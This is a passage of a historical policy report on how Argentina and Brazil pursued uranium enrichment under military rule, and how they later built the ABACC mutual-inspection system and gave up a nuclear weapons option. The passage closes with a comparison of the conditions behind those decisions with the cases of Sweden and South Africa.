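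On 11 November, before the result was in, Castro Madero told the president-elect, Raúl Alfonsín, that the secret project had succeeded. On 19 November the newspaper *Clarín* announced that Argentina was producing its own enriched uranium. The claim was true, but the uranium was barely more enriched than natural uranium. Rodrigo Mallea, an Argentine diplomat who has studied the two programs, notes in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña* that the announcement still raised doubts at home and abroad about the project's purpose.

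### Brazil buys an industry from West Germany

Brazil had chosen light-water reactors and depended on other countries for enriched fuel. The American company Westinghouse was to supply its first power reactor, Angra I, but in 1974 the United States said it would no longer guarantee the fuel. Oil prices had recently more than tripled, and President Ernesto Geisel, a general, wanted energy that foreigners could not cut off. In 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight large reactors and the technology for every stage of the fuel cycle, from uranium mining to reprocessing.

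The weakest part of the deal was enrichment. Germany offered its jet-nozzle process, in which a blade splits a fast stream of gas as it rounds a tight curve. South Africa used a related method. Nobody had run the jet-nozzle process on an industrial scale, and it used even more electricity than gaseous diffusion. Brazilian physicists, whom the government had left out of the negotiations, protested. At a Senate inquiry that opened in 1978, critics asked whether Brazil had bought a process that was ready to use or one that still needed research.

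The IAEA had the right to inspect everything that came from Germany. But the head of Brazil's state nuclear company, Paulo Nogueira Batista, pointed out that these safeguards did not cover nuclear work outside the agreement. In 1976 the writer Norman Gall warned in *Foreign Policy* that inspectors had no good way to police know-how. His concern proved justified when the navy later recruited Brazilians trained in the official program to work on its own, uninspected centrifuges.

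### The parallel program

By the late 1970s the armed forces had concluded that the German agreement would not give Brazil control of enrichment. In 1979, under President João Figueiredo, another general, they began what became known as the parallel program. The National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) coordinated it, but each service chose its own projects.

| Service | Main project | Result |
|---|---|---|
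| Navy | Centrifuges to enrich uranium, and a reactor for a submarine | First enrichment in September 1982 |
| Army | A graphite reactor that could have produced plutonium | Did not succeed |
| Air force | Enrichment with lasers | Did not succeed; officers restarted it in the late 1980s |

In August 2026, the Brasília newspaper Correio Braziliense reported on interviews with two historians of Brazil's nuclear program, Carlo Patti and Ana Maria Ribeiro de Andrade. According to the report, the armed services avoided international inspection by working with civilian research institutes outside the inspectors' reach. The navy gained most from this. It had no technical university of its own, so it sought out civilian experts, while the army and air force worked largely by themselves.

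The naval engineer Othon Luiz Pinheiro da Silva had proposed mastering the fuel cycle first and then building a submarine reactor. His team used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outward. The team had two at first and nine by 1984. By 1987 a research institute in São Paulo had made several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2%, which was far too little, and far too weakly enriched, for a bomb.

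In September 1987 President José Sarney, the first civilian to govern after military rule, announced the navy's success as a national achievement. But by then another part of the military's work had become public, and his government was denying it.

### The shafts at Serra do Cachimbo

In 1986 Brazilians learned that the air force had drilled deep shafts at its weapons range in the Serra do Cachimbo, a remote part of the Amazon. One was about 1.2 metres wide and 320 metres deep. They looked like preparations for an underground nuclear test, but the government denied this until 1990.

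Fernando Collor, who became president that year, flew to the site and threw a symbolic shovelful of cement into a shaft. In October *The New York Times* reported that his science minister, the physicist José Goldemberg, said the government had discovered a secret military plan to build a bomb. Collor had reportedly received a secret 50-page report on the project the month before, but the report has never surfaced.

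According to Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist cited by Dunlap, Collor's own officials had inspected the shafts and found them useless for a test. The shafts had no cabling or other equipment, and there was water at the bottom. Collor may have wanted to reassure Argentina and the United States, or to show the armed forces who was in charge. Either motive would have given him reason to make the project look more advanced than it was, but neither explains why the air force had dug such deep and expensive shafts years earlier.

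### Why a civilian president could not easily take control

De Klerk could end South Africa's program by giving orders to two state bodies and the defence force. Sarney had no such simple chain of command in Brazil, where each military service had its own laboratories, staff and budget. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) attributes this arrangement to rivalry over scarce money rather than to a deliberate plan. An officer in one project might know little about the others, so a president who questioned the navy might not learn what the air force was doing.

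The money was also hard to trace. It came from the armed services, the National Security Council and CNEN, whose president, Rex Nazaré Alves, opened a series of bank accounts in 1981 to channel funds to the secret projects. A civilian government could not determine the program's size or purpose from the ordinary nuclear budget, and the people best able to explain the program were those running it.

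Even a president who knew about the projects needed the military's cooperation to stop them. Officers still had great influence after 1985, and Sarney approved continuing all the existing projects. The political scientist Michael Barletta, who interviewed dozens of participants, judged that Sarney may have acquiesced rather than enthusiastically supported them. It is unclear how much Sarney knew about the shafts when his government denied their purpose.

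José Luiz de Santana Carvalho, whom Collor's government put in charge of CNEN in 1990, later wrote that all the sensitive files on Brazil's weapons program disappeared from its offices the night before he took over. His predecessor had distributed most of the documents to the armed services' intelligence branches. Officials intercepted a few papers on their way out of the building, and these remain classified. Brazil's new civilian leadership lost the files before reading them, whereas South Africa destroyed its policy files on a president's orders.

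### Were they building a bomb?

Both countries refused to sign the NPT, and many foreigners took this as a sign that they wanted nuclear weapons. Mallea attributes the refusal to their shared view that the treaty was discriminatory and did little to make the nuclear powers disarm. As a diplomat, he has an interest in that explanation, but later events support it. Elected governments kept refusing for more than a decade after military rule ended, until Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of a plan to build a bomb.

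The claim to a right to peaceful nuclear explosions is more revealing, because the two countries came to disagree about it. Both had defended the right when they negotiated the Tlatelolco treaty in the 1960s. In the early 1980s Argentine officials proposed a joint statement giving it up, and Brazil turned down such proposals for the next ten years. Besides the legal claim, Brazil had deep shafts and, according to Patti, a secret air force project to develop nuclear explosives for civil purposes such as opening oil wells or diverting rivers. As the South African program showed, the work would have been much the same as for a weapon.

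American officials at the time saw a risk that Argentina and Brazil would build nuclear weapons, but their assessments did not establish that either country had decided to. Spektor reports that the CIA saw major incentives for both countries to develop weapons, which is a judgement about motives. In October 1977 the US embassy in Buenos Aires reported that some Argentines feared ratifying the Tlatelolco treaty would weaken their position against Brazil, while others wanted to use ratification to get better treatment from Washington. This again suggests that the government was keeping an option for bargaining. Both countries also worked on missile technology, which added to foreign suspicions, though Brazil's project included rockets for launching satellites.

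Spektor finds that some Brazilian officers wanted the country to have a nuclear weapons program one day, but they never became dominant. The navy, which argued for submarine propulsion and against weapons, won the struggle for money and authority. He concludes from the surviving documents and interviews that the parallel program aimed at low-level enrichment and that highly enriched uranium was a distant prospect.

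This finding fits what each service achieved. The air force would have needed fissile material for a bomb, and neither its lasers nor the army's reactor provided any. Only the navy, which opposed a bomb, had a working enrichment method, so it controlled the most likely source of uranium for one. Dividing the program among the services hid it from civilians, but also made it harder for officers who wanted a bomb to bring together what they needed.

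Spektor's evidence has limits, and he acknowledges that documents on Brazil's program are scarce. One of his main sources is a three-day group interview with former officials, held in Rio de Janeiro in 2012. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler 2015) lists the participants. The Brazilians had all made their careers in diplomacy or government, and none had run a military laboratory. They were well placed to describe policy toward Argentina, but less likely to know what air force engineers had planned in the Amazon. The editors compared the officials' memories with diplomatic documents, but these are also more likely to record what ministries knew than what the armed services hid from them.

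Some of the evidence against Brazil also needs careful reading. The Brazilian Physical Society said in a technical report that the navy's enrichment plant at Aramar could produce uranium enriched to 90% and that a bomb might be a month away. This was an estimate of the plant's capability, not evidence that anyone had ordered such uranium. A secret memorandum to the president in February 1985 discussed sharing the new technology with other Latin American countries. Barletta took this to mean that leaders valued mastering the technology mainly for prestige.

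Most likely, the Brazilian state as a whole had no program to build a bomb, but part of the air force worked toward a nuclear explosive. Hibbs reaches a similar view, partly from a government adviser who described a secret project at a very early stage. Supporters who called the device peaceful would not have had to win an argument for a weapon. No known document shows that a president decided to build one, but many files are missing or classified, so the lack of such a document is weaker evidence than it would be in a country with open archives.

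For Argentina, the evidence that CNEA was developing a weapon is weaker still. Its plans predated the junta, its enrichment design suited reactor fuel, and no test site has come to light. The main evidence of a weapons effort concerns the army. In 2006 *Clarín* reported that between 1980 and 1982 a small group of physicists and engineers, working for General Leopoldo Galtieri, designed a laboratory to make plutonium metal and a neutron reflector. Both bombs and reactors can use a reflector, which returns escaping neutrons to the core. The laboratory's main designer, Colonel Ricardo Rapacioli, described the work as military in a 1989 résumé supporting his promotion.

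Rapacioli had a reason to make his work sound important to the army, but little reason to invent a secret bomb project that his superiors could check, so the group probably existed. As far as anyone has shown, it produced only designs, and Dunlap does not identify a supply of plutonium that it could have used. Argentina's leaders kept a weapons option open, and Galtieri may have wanted to go further, but his government fell after its defeat in the Falklands in 1982.

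Dunlap writes in his introduction that neither government seriously pursued a weapon, but in his abstract he writes that both countries ended "early-stage weapons development programs". Both descriptions are defensible if "program" includes design work by a few officers without a government decision behind it.

### What changed under civilian rule

Alfonsín took office in December 1983 and could investigate most of Argentina's nuclear work by investigating CNEA. According to Mallea, he appointed a special commission, which found that CNEA had not intended to develop weapons. That finding does not settle what Galtieri's group was doing, because the group worked for the army. Alfonsín also created a department for nuclear affairs and disarmament in the foreign ministry, which gave civilian diplomats more say in decisions that CNEA had dominated.

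The economic crisis probably limited CNEA more than any order did, and Alfonsín kept Pilcaniyeu open. In 1985 and 1986 technicians fixed its troublesome compressors, and CNEA hoped to supply slightly enriched fuel to the power reactors. The elected government still wanted to control the whole fuel cycle, as its predecessors had, and still refused to join the NPT.

Civilian rule changed less in Brazil at first. In September 1985 Sarney appointed a commission of 17 people, 12 of them from outside government, to review the nuclear program. They recommended gradual mutual inspection with Argentina, but also wanted Brazil to master the full fuel cycle and choose an enrichment method for industrial use within three years. Support for enrichment therefore extended beyond the armed forces. The 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, although the government was still denying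 the purpose of the Cachimbo shafts.

The next two presidents, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Collor in Brazil, broke more sharply with past nuclear policy. Spektor describes both as willing and able to limit the military's role in nuclear decisions. Both had also won office promising to control inflation, and costly nuclear programs that deterred foreign investors had become harder to defend. The two countries were already opening their secret plants to each other.

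Collor closed Cachimbo, but the navy's program continued after he left office. In August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, campaigning for re-election, attended the start of assembly of the nuclear section at the navy's propulsion laboratory in Iperó and promised to find the money to finish the submarine. Correio Braziliense noted that the project was 47 years old. One of Lula's rivals, Renan Santos, was campaigning for a Brazilian atomic bomb, though he conceded that the country could not have one within ten years.

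## How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have sent inspectors into each other's nuclear plants since 1992. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which organizes the visits, is still the only nuclear inspectorate that two countries run for themselves. The first known proposal for mutual inspections came about 15 years before they began. The two countries signed their first nuclear agreement in 1980, when generals governed both and each had a secret enrichment project.

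Much of what we know about how Argentine and Brazilian officials saw each other comes from the 2012 group interview edited by Mallea and colleagues. The editors warn that participants tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than it was. Diplomats from both countries present it as a success that no one at home opposed, which helps them resist outside demands for closer inspection.

### Early proposals

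The two countries competed for influence in South America but often worked together at the IAEA. In 1962 they agreed to take turns holding the seat on its Board of Governors that went to the region's most advanced nuclear country. Between 1967 and 1979 their officials tried and failed four times to draft a bilateral nuclear agreement, three times at Brazil's initiative and once at Argentina's. In September 1976 Admiral Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's nuclear commission (CNEA), proposed a joint declaration to dispel suspicions about both programs, but Brazil turned it down.

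The earliest known plan for mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who proposed it on a trip to Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. The two countries would inspect each other outside the NPT, which he argued would ease suspicion in Washington and elsewhere. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once. Argentine officials liked it and spent years trying to interest Brazil in something similar. American diplomats also came to support it, once pressure had failed and the CIA had begun to report that neither country was building a bomb. The United States later helped to pay for training in nuclear accounting and inspection.

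### The dispute over the Itaipu dam

In 1973 Brazil and Paraguay began work on a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu on the Paraná River, a few miles upstream of Argentina. Brazil expected it to supply about 30% of its energy. Argentina planned its own dam downstream at Corpus, and feared that Itaipu would make Corpus impossible and that changing water levels would harm its river ports. Some Argentines imagined Brazil using Itaipu as a "water bomb" by opening the floodgates to flood the plains.

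A high dam at Corpus would back water up against the foot of Itaipu and could flood its turbine chambers, so the governments had to agree on a level for each dam. This was a fairly ordinary engineering problem, but mistrust made it much harder to solve. Oscar Camilión, Argentina's ambassador to Brazil from 1976 to 1981, recalled that Argentina had long avoided building roads in its border region for fear of a Brazilian occupation. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who advised Brazil's foreign minister and later held the post himself, said that Brazilian officers had trained for a war with Argentina as the most likely one. Roberto Ornstein, a retired naval captain who handled CNEA's international affairs, was less troubled by such plans. He said that armed forces need a possible enemy to justify their budgets, and that Argentina could hardly have prepared for a war against Uruguay.

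Both sides took extreme positions. Ornstein recalled that Argentina based its demands on a once-in-ten-thousand-years flood, although international practice is to use the average rise. The Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves said that by the end, negotiators were arguing over 50 centimetres, which was also the margin of error. A deal was almost ready in the last months of President Geisel's government, but then Brazil's energy minister persuaded Geisel to install 20 turbines instead of 18, and the talks stalled.

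João Figueiredo, who succeeded Geisel in March 1979, had lived in Argentina as a child during his family's exile and wanted to settle the dispute over the Itaipu dam within a year. Argentina's junta also had reason to compromise, because it had nearly gone to war with Chile in late 1978. In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement in which Argentina accepted the plans for Itaipu and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the rules for using that part of the Paraná.

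The nuclear agreement came only seven months after the dam settlement because Brazil had been holding it back. Some Brazilian diplomats had argued that nuclear cooperation would make the dam dispute matter less, but Geisel and the foreign ministry's political department insisted on settling the dispute first.

### An agreement between two generals

Figueiredo went to Buenos Aires in May 1980, the first Brazilian head of state to visit since 1935, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with General Jorge Videla. Castro Neves and an Argentine colleague had drafted it in pencil. The agreement made joint industrial projects possible, and technical experts from the two countries began to meet informally. Neither government promised to give up nuclear weapons or to let the other inspect its plants.

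Intelligence services in both countries had been reporting that a nuclear arms race was possible. People who had seen the plants tended to worry less. In 1974 Castro Neves, then a junior diplomat in Buenos Aires, took a list of questions from Brazilian experts to the Atucha reactor. He asked how long fuel stayed in the reactor and how often operators replaced it, because the answers would help show whether the plutonium was suitable for weapons. After five or six questions the director told him, "You don't need to worry, we're not building the bomb."

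Argentina caused more alarm in 1978 when it announced its reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. Lampreia called this perhaps the most anxious moment in the relationship. Castro Neves said the anxiety soon passed because Brazilian technicians visited Ezeiza and saw that the plant was too small to be a threat. Argentina also had little fuel to reprocess there, because the used fuel from its power reactors was under IAEA inspection and Argentina needed German or Canadian permission to reprocess it.

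American pressure gave the two military governments a common grievance. In 1977 the Carter administration sent Warren Christopher, a senior State Department official, to talk Brazil out of its nuclear deal with West Germany. Christopher later returned as secretary of state to sign a nuclear agreement with Brazil, and according to Lampreia he called the earlier trip "the biggest mistake in my life". Lampreia believed that Washington had also tried to set the two neighbours against each other. If so, Argentina did not cooperate, and Camilión surprised both foreign ministries by telling a newspaper that his country saw no military purpose in the German deal.

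### Telling the neighbour first

In November 1983 Argentina's military government told Figueiredo by letter that it could enrich uranium, before announcing this publicly. The letter soon reached the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy looked into the power supply of the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it did not have enough electricity to run its compressors on a significant scale. This reassured officials in Brasília, though Brazil still sped up its own enrichment work.

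José Sarney, by then Brazil's president, returned the courtesy in 1987. Before he announced that Brazil could enrich uranium too, he sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell President Raúl Alfonsín in person. Ricupero thought the announcement made further agreement easier. Brazil's nuclear officials had resisted any limits while Argentina was ahead, but now it was "as if we had tied the game".

Early warning let each president hear about a plant from his counterpart before his own officers or the press could present it as a threat, though the warning proved nothing about the plant's purpose.

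Brazil gave no such warning about the shafts at Cachimbo, which *Folha* revealed in August 1986. Afterwards it gave Argentina an informal note saying they were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said that relations were very good and that his government did not ask for more. Ornstein remembered some bewilderment but no major concern. Hindsight may have softened these memories, because at a workshop in 1996 nobody disputed the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. Alfonsín's government decided that a public quarrel would do more harm than good.

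### Presidents visit the secret plants

About five months after Argentina's enrichment announcement, Roberto Abdenur, a member of the Brazilian foreign minister's staff, unofficially suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed and said it also wanted to explore mutual inspections. The Brazilian foreign ministry then found no support for the idea elsewhere in the government and had to withdraw it. Brazil's long refusal to give up peaceful explosions therefore hid a disagreement between its diplomats and other parts of the government.

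Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections in March 1985, as Brazil's generals were leaving power. Sarney's new government turned the proposal down but agreed to a working group. Suspicion remained, and about a month before the two presidents first met, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

The presidents met at the Iguaçu falls at the end of November 1985 and declared that their nuclear programs were solely for peaceful purposes. Alfonsín also asked to see the Itaipu dam, which Saracho explained as a way to show that the old dispute was over.

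Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment site at Iperó in April 1988. That November Sarney went to Ezeiza. (One chapter of the oral history has Alfonsín visiting a different enrichment plant, at Resende, in 1986. The 1988 date is more plausible, because Brazil did not announce its enrichment success until September 1987.) Rex Nazaré Alves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against opening a plant to Alfonsín because he feared, correctly, that it would create pressure for more openness.

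Once Alfonsín had been inside Iperó, Brazilian officials could less easily argue that the site was too secret for Argentine engineers, although a president on a tour cannot tell how much uranium a plant has made or where it went. Meanwhile, specialists from both countries met every month, alternating between the two countries, to work out how regular checks could operate. One of ABACC's directors later told Dunlap that the system they were designing was "a sort of mini-IAEA".

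### The agreements of 1990 to 1998

Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, who succeeded Alfonsín and Sarney, met in November 1990 and adopted a common system of accounting and control, with one set of rules for recording and checking all nuclear material in both countries. In July 1991 they signed a bilateral agreement that banned all nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones, and created ABACC to run the system. Five months later the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA. The dates of both 1991 agreements in the table come from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

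| Step | Signed or adopted | In force | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common accounting system | November 1990 | Applied by ABACC from 1992 | One set of rules for both countries |
| Bilateral agreement | 18 July 1991 | 12 December 1991 | Ban on all nuclear explosives; ABACC |
| Four-party agreement | December 1991 | March 1994 | IAEA inspection of all nuclear material |
| Tlatelolco treaty | 1967, amended in 1992 | 1994 for both | Regional ban on nuclear weapons |
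| NPT | 1968 | Argentina 10 February 1995, Brazil 18 September 1998 | Global commitment |

Amendments made in 1992 made the Tlatelolco treaty easier for both countries to accept. Under the original text, both the IAEA and the treaty's own council could carry out special inspections. The amended text allows only the IAEA to do so, so fewer foreigners would have a right to enter the enrichment plants.

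Joining the NPT changed little in practice, because IAEA inspectors were already checking all the nuclear material in both countries and the IAEA accepted the four-party agreement as meeting the treaty's requirements. The main change was that the two governments gave up their objection to a treaty they had long called discriminatory.

### How an ABACC inspection works

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. In 2024 it had 47 Argentine and 53 Brazilian inspectors on its list and called on about half of them. The inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during a mission. Each government nominates its candidates, and a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians appoints them. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians plans the work. Its secretary and deputy secretary,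 one from each country, swap positions every year.

Operators record the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in their plants. ABACC analyses reports of this material and passes the data to the IAEA. Inspectors from both agencies audit the records together at the plant and compare them with the material there. They weigh containers, measure the material with portable instruments that don't damage it, and take samples so that a laboratory can determine how much uranium there is and what share of it is U-235. Environmental samples can pick up stray uranium particles, which might reveal undeclared enrichment. Seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

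ABACC has no laboratories of its own. According to Dunlap, an Argentine laboratory may analyse samples from Brazil, or the other way round, and the two countries split ABACC's budget of about $5 million a year equally. ABACC's directors told him that using working engineers as inspectors has an advantage over the IAEA's approach, because they know the technology of each plant in detail.

The figures for 2024 show how differently the work falls on the two countries.

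| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under inspection | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 |
| Checks of a plant's whole inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspectors' work | 156 | 387 |

Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up more than twice as many days of inspection. One reason is that operators at the Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. Nearly all the unannounced inspections were in Brazil, probably because of its centrifuge plants. Operators can change what a centrifuge plant produces fairly quickly, so inspectors would learn less if they always came on dates the operators expected.

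ABACC reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025, up from 112 inspections the year before. The two countries held 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material, most of which would need further enrichment or reprocessing before anyone could use it in a bomb.

ABACC's secretariat evaluates the results for both governments, and the IAEA draws its own conclusions. However, the two agencies often rely on the same data because they share much of their equipment, including cameras. In 2024 the secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken the bilateral agreement.

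If the figures do not match, inspectors first look for an error in the measurements or records, as they did in South Africa. If an anomaly remains, the commission must notify the government concerned, which has to correct it. If one country seriously breaches the 1991 agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The IAEA's Board of Governors can also report a country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's involvement matters because half of ABACC's commission comes from the country under suspicion. It also protects other countries in case the two friendly neighbours overlook each other's violations.

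### Why they accepted each other's inspectors

Argentina and Brazil had refused to join the NPT for more than 20 years, yet by March 1994 they had accepted nearly all the inspections it requires. This suggests that they objected less to inspection than to unequal status in a treaty made by others. In ABACC the two countries have equal rights, equal numbers of officials and equal shares of the costs. Equality in technology also mattered, if Ricupero was right that Brazil's nuclear officials became more flexible only after they had caught up.

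It is harder to explain why the two countries were willing to risk their trade secrets. Ornstein recalled that both wanted to protect their industrial secrets, Brazil perhaps more than Argentina. Yet each agreed to let in engineers from the other's nuclear industry, who might seem more likely than IAEA officials to copy a design. It probably helped that Argentina enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion and Brazil by centrifuge, which made each side's secrets less useful to the other. Each country could also retaliate if the other's inspectors stole anything. The legal wording cannot have made the difference, because the IAEA's obligation to protect commercial and industrial secrets under the four-party agreement also appears in its standard agreement with NPT members.

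The economic argument fits the later steps better than the earlier ones. Trade between the two countries was modest when the generals signed the 1980 agreement. After the Iguaçu meeting of 1985, the governments worked toward economic integration. In March 1991 they founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay, four months before they created ABACC. By then both governments also wanted to win back foreign investors their nuclear programs had put off.

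The two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014 stressed the role of technical staff. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine, said that trust began among engineers and later reached the politicians. She doubted that the model would work elsewhere, but her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto thought parts of it could be useful even in the Middle East. The engineers did get on well early, and visits by Brazilian technicians to Ezeiza calmed fears. But their trust alone was not enough, because they could not get a nuclear agreement signed while their governments were quarrelling over a dam.

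Military governments settled the Itaipu dispute and signed the first nuclear agreement, so democratization, which some scholars credit for the bargain, cannot explain all of it. But under military rule, neither country gave the other a right to inspect anything. The visits to enrichment plants and the creation of ABACC came under civilian presidents. Figueiredo's government was also wary of getting close to Alfonsín, because Brazil's generals did not want voters to follow Argentina's example before the military was ready to leave power.

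Opening the plants helped these presidents assert authority over their own armed forces, which gave them a reason to do it that the generals lacked. But civilian rule did not guarantee rapid progress. Tancredo Neves, Brazil's president-elect, died in 1985 before taking office, and Sarney replaced him. Former officials told Mallea and colleagues that Neves was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney was and would probably have moved more slowly.

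### The submarine and the politics of 2026

Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine, now due in 2038, will pose a new problem for the inspectors. Its reactor will use uranium that would normally be under inspection, but navies keep reactor designs and submarine movements secret, and inspectors cannot visit a submarine at sea. A government could claim to need uranium for a submarine and then use it in a bomb, and inspectors might find out too late.

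Argentina and Brazil's 1991 bilateral agreement treats nuclear propulsion as a peaceful use, so it permits nuclear-powered submarines. Argentina's nuclear planners had also recently wanted one. The four-party agreement lets Brazil use nuclear material in a submarine under special procedures, but Brazil must agree the arrangements with the IAEA. Normal inspections resume once the material is no longer used for propulsion. Brazil opened talks on these arrangements in 2022. No country has yet put such procedures into practice, though Australia needs similar ones for the submarines it plans to get from the United States and Britain.

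The main difficulty is deciding how much inspectors must see, and when, to be confident that all the fuel is accounted for. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which it would have to enrich much further to make a bomb, so its submarine is less of a proliferation risk than one that runs on weapon-grade fuel. But Brazil makes its own fuel and has long refused to adopt the IAEA's stronger inspection protocol of 1997.

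ABACC's leaders are on good terms with the Brazilian navy. In 2024 they attended a submarine launch at the navy's invitation, and ABACC's secretary gave a lecture on inspection and the nuclear-powered submarine. In December 2025 the navy's technology centre helped ABACC train 12 inspectors, half of them from the IAEA, in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC 2025). These contacts probably make access easier, but they may also lead outsiders to ask how hard ABACC would press the navy in a dispute. Brazil will therefore need the IAEA's approval to reassure them.

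Renan Santos, the candidate who called for a Brazilian bomb, finished fourth in the first round of the presidential election on 4 October 2026. He won 2.24% of the vote, or about 2.7 million votes, according to Tarde's *Renan Santos diz que não apoiará Lula nem Flávio no 2º turno* (2026). His vote share is a poor measure of support for the bomb, because people had many other reasons to vote for or against him. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.77%, according to Global Times' *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). A future president who wanted a bomb would have to change the constitution and leave the bilateral agreement, the Tlatelolco treaty and the NPT. The president would also have to keep Argentine inspectors out of the enrichment plants, which would alert Argentina at once.

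Relations between the two presidents are a more immediate concern. In the 1970s, resentment of American pressure brought Argentina and Brazil together, but their current leaders disagree about the United States. After his victory, Lula said Brazil would not be "anyone's backyard", a message aimed at Donald Trump, according to KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is an ally of Trump and has called Lula corrupt and a communist.

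So far the inspectors have kept working together. In the week after Lula's re-election, ten new Argentine inspectors took ABACC's training course in Buenos Aires. On 3 November the committee that oversees the four-party agreement held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro, with officials from both foreign ministries, both nuclear regulators, ABACC and the IAEA.

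## Which conditions explain the four decisions

Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of building a bomb by agreeing to monitor each other's nuclear programs. Sweden and South Africa had no such partner, so a regional bargain can explain at most two of the four decisions. The table compares the countries on the four conditions proposed at the start and on a fifth, a reduced threat from abroad, which South Africa's leaders gave as their reason for disarming.

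| Condition | Sweden | South Africa | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central state control | Present: a state agency and a company with majority state ownership | Present: two state bodies under a cabinet committee | Present: one commission did nearly all the work | Partial: all state-run, but split among three armed services |
| Change of regime | Absent: same party led the government throughout | Partial: new president, but the outgoing regime acted | Present: civilian rule from 1983 | Present: civilian rule from 1985 |
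| Security guarantee | Partial: officers inferred one | Absent: government hoped to force one | Absent: no promise of nuclear protection | Absent: no promise of nuclear protection |
| Regional bargain | Absent: no deal with a rival | Absent: 1988 peace settlement left out nuclear weapons | Present: with Brazil | Present: with Argentina |
| Reduced external threat | Absent: Soviet Union as strong as before | Present: Cuban troops leaving Angola | Partial: dam dispute settled, but war with Britain in 1982 | Partial: dam dispute settled |

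Several of these entries are judgement calls. De Klerk was a new president, but he came from the party that had built the bombs, and he dismantled them before the Black majority could vote. Argentina, Brazil and the United States all belonged to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence pact. The treaty was a poor substitute for a security guarantee, because Argentina and Brazil were each other's main rivals and the United States backed Britain against Argentina in the Falklands War.

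Sweden is the hardest case for most explanations. It had no change of regime, made no bargain with a rival and still faced the Soviet Union. It signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and later ratified it, even though Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August.

### The selection problem

This report groups these four countries because they all gave up their weapons programs. Their cases can show that a condition was not necessary, since one country that stopped without it is enough, but not that a condition was sufficient, meaning that it always leads a state to stop. Testing that requires looking at states that had the same condition and kept the bomb. For example, all four countries had a state-backed nuclear research organization, but so did every country that built an arsenal.

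South Africa is also unusual among countries that have considered nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (summaries of his paper differ), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb therefore never got it, though some had little choice, such as Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel bombed. Of the ten that got it, only South Africa has dismantled its arsenal, so Sweden, Argentina and Brazil are better guides to how weapons programs usually end.

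The number of countries that have had nuclear weapons programs depends on what qualifies as a program. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) counts 37 countries that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity since 1945. By 2005 only ten were still doing so, the fewest since the early 1950s. The total includes countries whose governments seriously considered the bomb but never ordered one, as well as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons.

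Müller and Schmidt chose this broad definition because governments hide weapons work and often avoid a formal decision. They criticize an earlier statistical study in which Singh and Way classed Sweden as having explored the bomb but never pursued it, even though Swedish scientists did detailed design work under the name of defence research. With a broad definition, researchers don't have to guess whether such work counts as pursuit. But it gives a country that briefly considered the bomb the same weight as one that built six, so the resulting figures show that stopping is common but not how hard it was.

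Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s wrongly expected almost every capable country to build the bomb. According to *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2011), many predicted 20 to 25 nuclear powers within a few decades because they did not distinguish between being able to build weapons and wanting them. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that in 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. McNamara could not have used ability alone to predict which four would build weapons.

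### Testing the conditions against countries that kept the bomb

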